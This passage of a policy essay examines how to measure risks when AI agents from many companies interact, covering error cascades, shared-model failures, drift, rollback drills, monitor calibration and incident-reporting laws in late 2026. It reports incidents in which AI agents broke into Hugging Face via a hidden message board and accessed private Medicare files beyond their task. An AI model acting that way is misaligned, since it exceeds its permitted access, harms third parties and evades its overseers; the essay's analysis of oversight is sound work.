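Experiments have measured how errors pass between agents in the same team, and a few incidents show effects on other companies. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address, but how often this happens is unknown.

Engineers have a suitable model from research on self-driving cars. In a study that Pan and colleagues describe, researchers injected errors into simulated software that detects objects and works out a car's position. They modeled each module's error rate as the sum of its own baseline and the errors triggered by earlier errors in other modules. This model did better than models that treated the modules as independent.

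The same idea could apply to companies whose agents trade with one another. If each error at one company triggers an average of 0.5 errors elsewhere, and each of those triggers 0.5 more, one original error leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 errors in total. At an average of 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or above, errors keep spreading until somebody intervenes or there are no more companies to reach. A modest change in how well companies check incoming data could therefore greatly change the total, but nobody has measured this average for agents in use. *The CASE Framework* includes 17 incidents in which interaction played a part, but they can't be used to estimate the average because the collection leaves out errors that the next company caught.

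To measure this risk, companies would have to attach a shared identifier to each transaction and keep that identifier as the transaction passed from one agent to the next. Investigators could then combine the companies' records, including those of transactions that went well. Even linking two companies' records can be slow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

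### A shared model that changes or goes down

Researchers have some evidence on how similarly models fail and how heavily companies rely on the same few suppliers. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents on the same model strongly tended to fail together. These studies, like the simulated market of language-model traders, make simultaneous failure plausible, but they don't show how many companies would be in trouble at once if a provider's update went wrong.

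An average failure rate doesn't show whether companies lose their agents on the same day. Suppose 1,000 companies each lose their agents on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an average of one company is affected per day, and more than five are affected on only about one day in 1,700. If all the companies depend on one model and every failure comes from that model, all 1,000 lose their agents on the same day and none do on the other 999. The average is the same in both cases, but a bank or temp agency that can help five companies at once is enough only when the failures are independent.

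An outage is easier to study than a bad update. When a model is unavailable, requests fail and engineers notice within minutes, although they may not know which tasks stopped halfway. After a bad update, agents keep working, so errors are harder to notice. For example, if the new version is slightly worse at reading faded decimal points, every company that uses it to make payments may send some for the wrong amount without any request failing.

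Providers could measure the effect of updates by giving each new version to a randomly chosen half of their customers first and comparing the two halves. Customers would have to record which version handled each run and share their failure counts. To measure the effect of outages, a company can cut its agents off from the model for an hour and count the half-finished payments. Researchers have begun similar trials on test systems. In one cited by Pan and colleagues, researchers injected faults into agents' web traffic and found that reliability depended on the surrounding software as well as the model.

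### Slow decline

A gradual loss of quality may produce no incident. Pan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that retrieves an outdated maintenance procedure and presents it as current. A technician follows the procedure, although no individual component appears to have failed. If more documents go out of date each month, the advice gets worse while every automatic check still passes.

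Small changes are also hard to detect in ordinary samples. Suppose the invoice reader's error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, a 50% increase in wrong amounts. A clerk who checks 100 invoices a month would expect to find one or two errors either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to check about 7,700 invoices from before the change and another 7,700 from after it. At 100 a month, checking the later invoices alone would take more than six years.

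Existing evidence doesn't show whether agents drift over time in real use. Emergence AI's claim that they do comes from its own simulated world, and most benchmarks start each task afresh, so effects can't build up from one task to the next. A company could test for drift by running the same set of invoices with known amounts, for example 1,000 of them, through its team of agents every week. Because the invoices never change, any decline in accuracy must come from the agents or their software. But the fixed set would miss a decline caused by changes in the work, such as a supplier's new invoice layout, so people would also have to check a random sample of current invoices.

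### Taking over and undoing the work

When one agent fails, a person can often step in, as the recoveries at Replit and PocketOS show. The closest measure of how prepared companies are is the Economist Enterprise survey, in which 30% had fully tested ways to roll back their agents' actions. This evidence covers one organisation at a time, and a rollback that works for one agent may not work for hundreds.

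Staff numbers limit how quickly a company can reverse its agents' errors. If a company's agents pay 10,000 invoices a day, and a fault that goes unnoticed for ten days makes 2% of the payments wrong, the company has 2,000 payments to reverse. At one hour each, ten clerks would need 25 working days, during which they could not do their usual work or stand in for the agents. If 50 companies had the same fault, many of them would be calling the same banks.

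How much can be undone also depends on the action. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and actions in a test environment as reversible. In practice, some actions fall in between. For example, a supplier may return an overpayment, and is more likely to do so the sooner the company asks.

Pan and colleagues suggest measuring the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it, and the share of rollbacks that succeed. A company could measure all three in an unannounced drill. It would switch off its agents, have the staff take over, and record how much work the staff completed and how many mistakes they made. To measure the effects of simultaneous failure, several companies would have to hold the drill on the same day, including any that rely on the same contractor for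 emergency staff.

### Planted faults and real-time detection

Closing most of these gaps requires better records of working systems, and real-time failure detection could provide some of them. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, defines it as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or calls a person. The need for it grows with the stakes, the difficulty of reversing the action, and how much the agent's design allows it to do, for example by keeping memory between sessions or choosing its own tools. No single check catches everything, so the Partnership proposes checks before an action, during it and across several steps. A check on the €125,000 payment might compare it with the supplier's earlier invoices before any money moves.

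The Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Calibration is difficult when failures are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 fails, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but raises a false alarm on 1% of good runs. In a million runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 112 would be real, and the staff checking the alarms might soon stop looking carefully.

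A company can calculate a failure rate from a monitor's alarms only if it knows what share of failures the monitor catches. Engineers can estimate that share with fault-injection trials, in which they plant known errors. In a live payment system, they could add invoices from a fictitious supplier whose bank account the company controls. If the monitor caught 300 of 500 planted errors and found 30 real ones, the estimated number of real errors would be 50 (30/0.6). But Xu and Gao found that planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. If the monitor catches only 30% of real errors, the true number is 100.

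Many companies would first have to improve their logs. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, the Partnership on AI found that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

Laws could require companies to pool information about incidents involving AI agents. One test of how far they do is a hypothetical case in which a provider updates a model and payment agents at 40 companies start overpaying suppliers. The companies lose €30 million in total, with no attacker and no injuries.

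| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover the overpayments? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not, even then |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Possibly |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting in force since 11 September 2026 | No |
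| Australian reporting law | Planned | Unknown |
| US federal reporting law | Under consideration | Unknown |

SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models, who must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Such incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The overpayments fit none of these categories. The companies running the agents would notice the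 overpayments first, but this law doesn't require them to report.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a real-world test of California's SB 53. About 1,200 agents found the hidden message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the local news site Mission Local, yet a state official testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that three of the law's four reporting categories did not apply and that the fourth, on deception, was doubtful. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This monitoring would help with another break-in but would not address incorrect payments.

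Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Paying invoices doesn't obviously fall under any of the high-risk uses, which include education, employment and law enforcement.

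The Act also has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable ones. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August. The provider in the example might have to report if the losses amounted to serious harm to property, but it would first need to learn that 40 customers had the same problem.

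Even the future rules may not handle a failure across several companies well. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system and one occurrence. The article is broader, since it covers a malfunction that leads to harm "directly or indirectly". The more likely problem is that each provider would report on its own system and nobody would combine the reports. The AI Office could combine some of them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it will receive reports from providers under its exclusive supervision, including those that build systems on their own general-purpose models.

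The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to issue an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting a product's security, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). This requirement does not cover an accidental misreading of a decimal point.

Australia plans to make AI breach reporting mandatory because an OpenAI agent gained access to private files containing general Medicare data in June, while it was collecting public health data. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September, through a public email inbox, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that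 notification was at their discretion. The government plans to introduce its bill next year.

The White House has declared that notification is not optional, but RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* points out that the statement names no penalties. A federal task force is considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that it has 120 days from 4 October, until the start of February, to make recommendations.

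A duty to report does not guarantee prompt reports. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, reported 165 data breaches from 2018–19 to 2024–25 and took 50 days or more to report 117 of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. It also could not require other organisations to tell it about breaches involving its customers' identifiers. None of the rules in the table that are already in force requires companies to report how many runs their agents completed, so even full compliance would produce incident counts without the number of runs needed to calculate an incident rate.

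### Do existing monitoring and liability cover it?

One reply is that companies don't need special arrangements for agents because they already monitor their software for outages and errors, and the law already makes them pay for damage they cause. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, expects existing regulation to deal with many of the emerging risks. Pan and colleagues argue that reliability engineers need no new statistical method to get started. MeriTalk quotes Jay Clayton, who heads the federal task force, on liability: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

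Existing safeguards work for some failures. Ordinary monitoring detects a model that is down, a tool that times out or an agent that repeats the same call a million times. Liability works when one company harms one customer and leaves a clear record. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

The same monitoring would miss the €125,000 payment, because no request or tool failed. An engineer could write a rule for unusually large payments, but Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, points out that relying on constraints alone assumes one can predict the failures. A slow rise in small errors would probably not break any rule.

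Liability has a similar weakness, because somebody has to discover the loss and trace it to a cause. Some of the 40 overpaying companies might never notice, and those that did could blame the model's provider, the maker of the harness or their own staff. Mohanty finds no settled framework for dividing responsibility among such parties. After the Medicare breach, the Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

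The threat of liability may reduce the data available, since a company that records its near-misses creates evidence that a future claimant could use. To account for this, Australia's plan is expected to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties.
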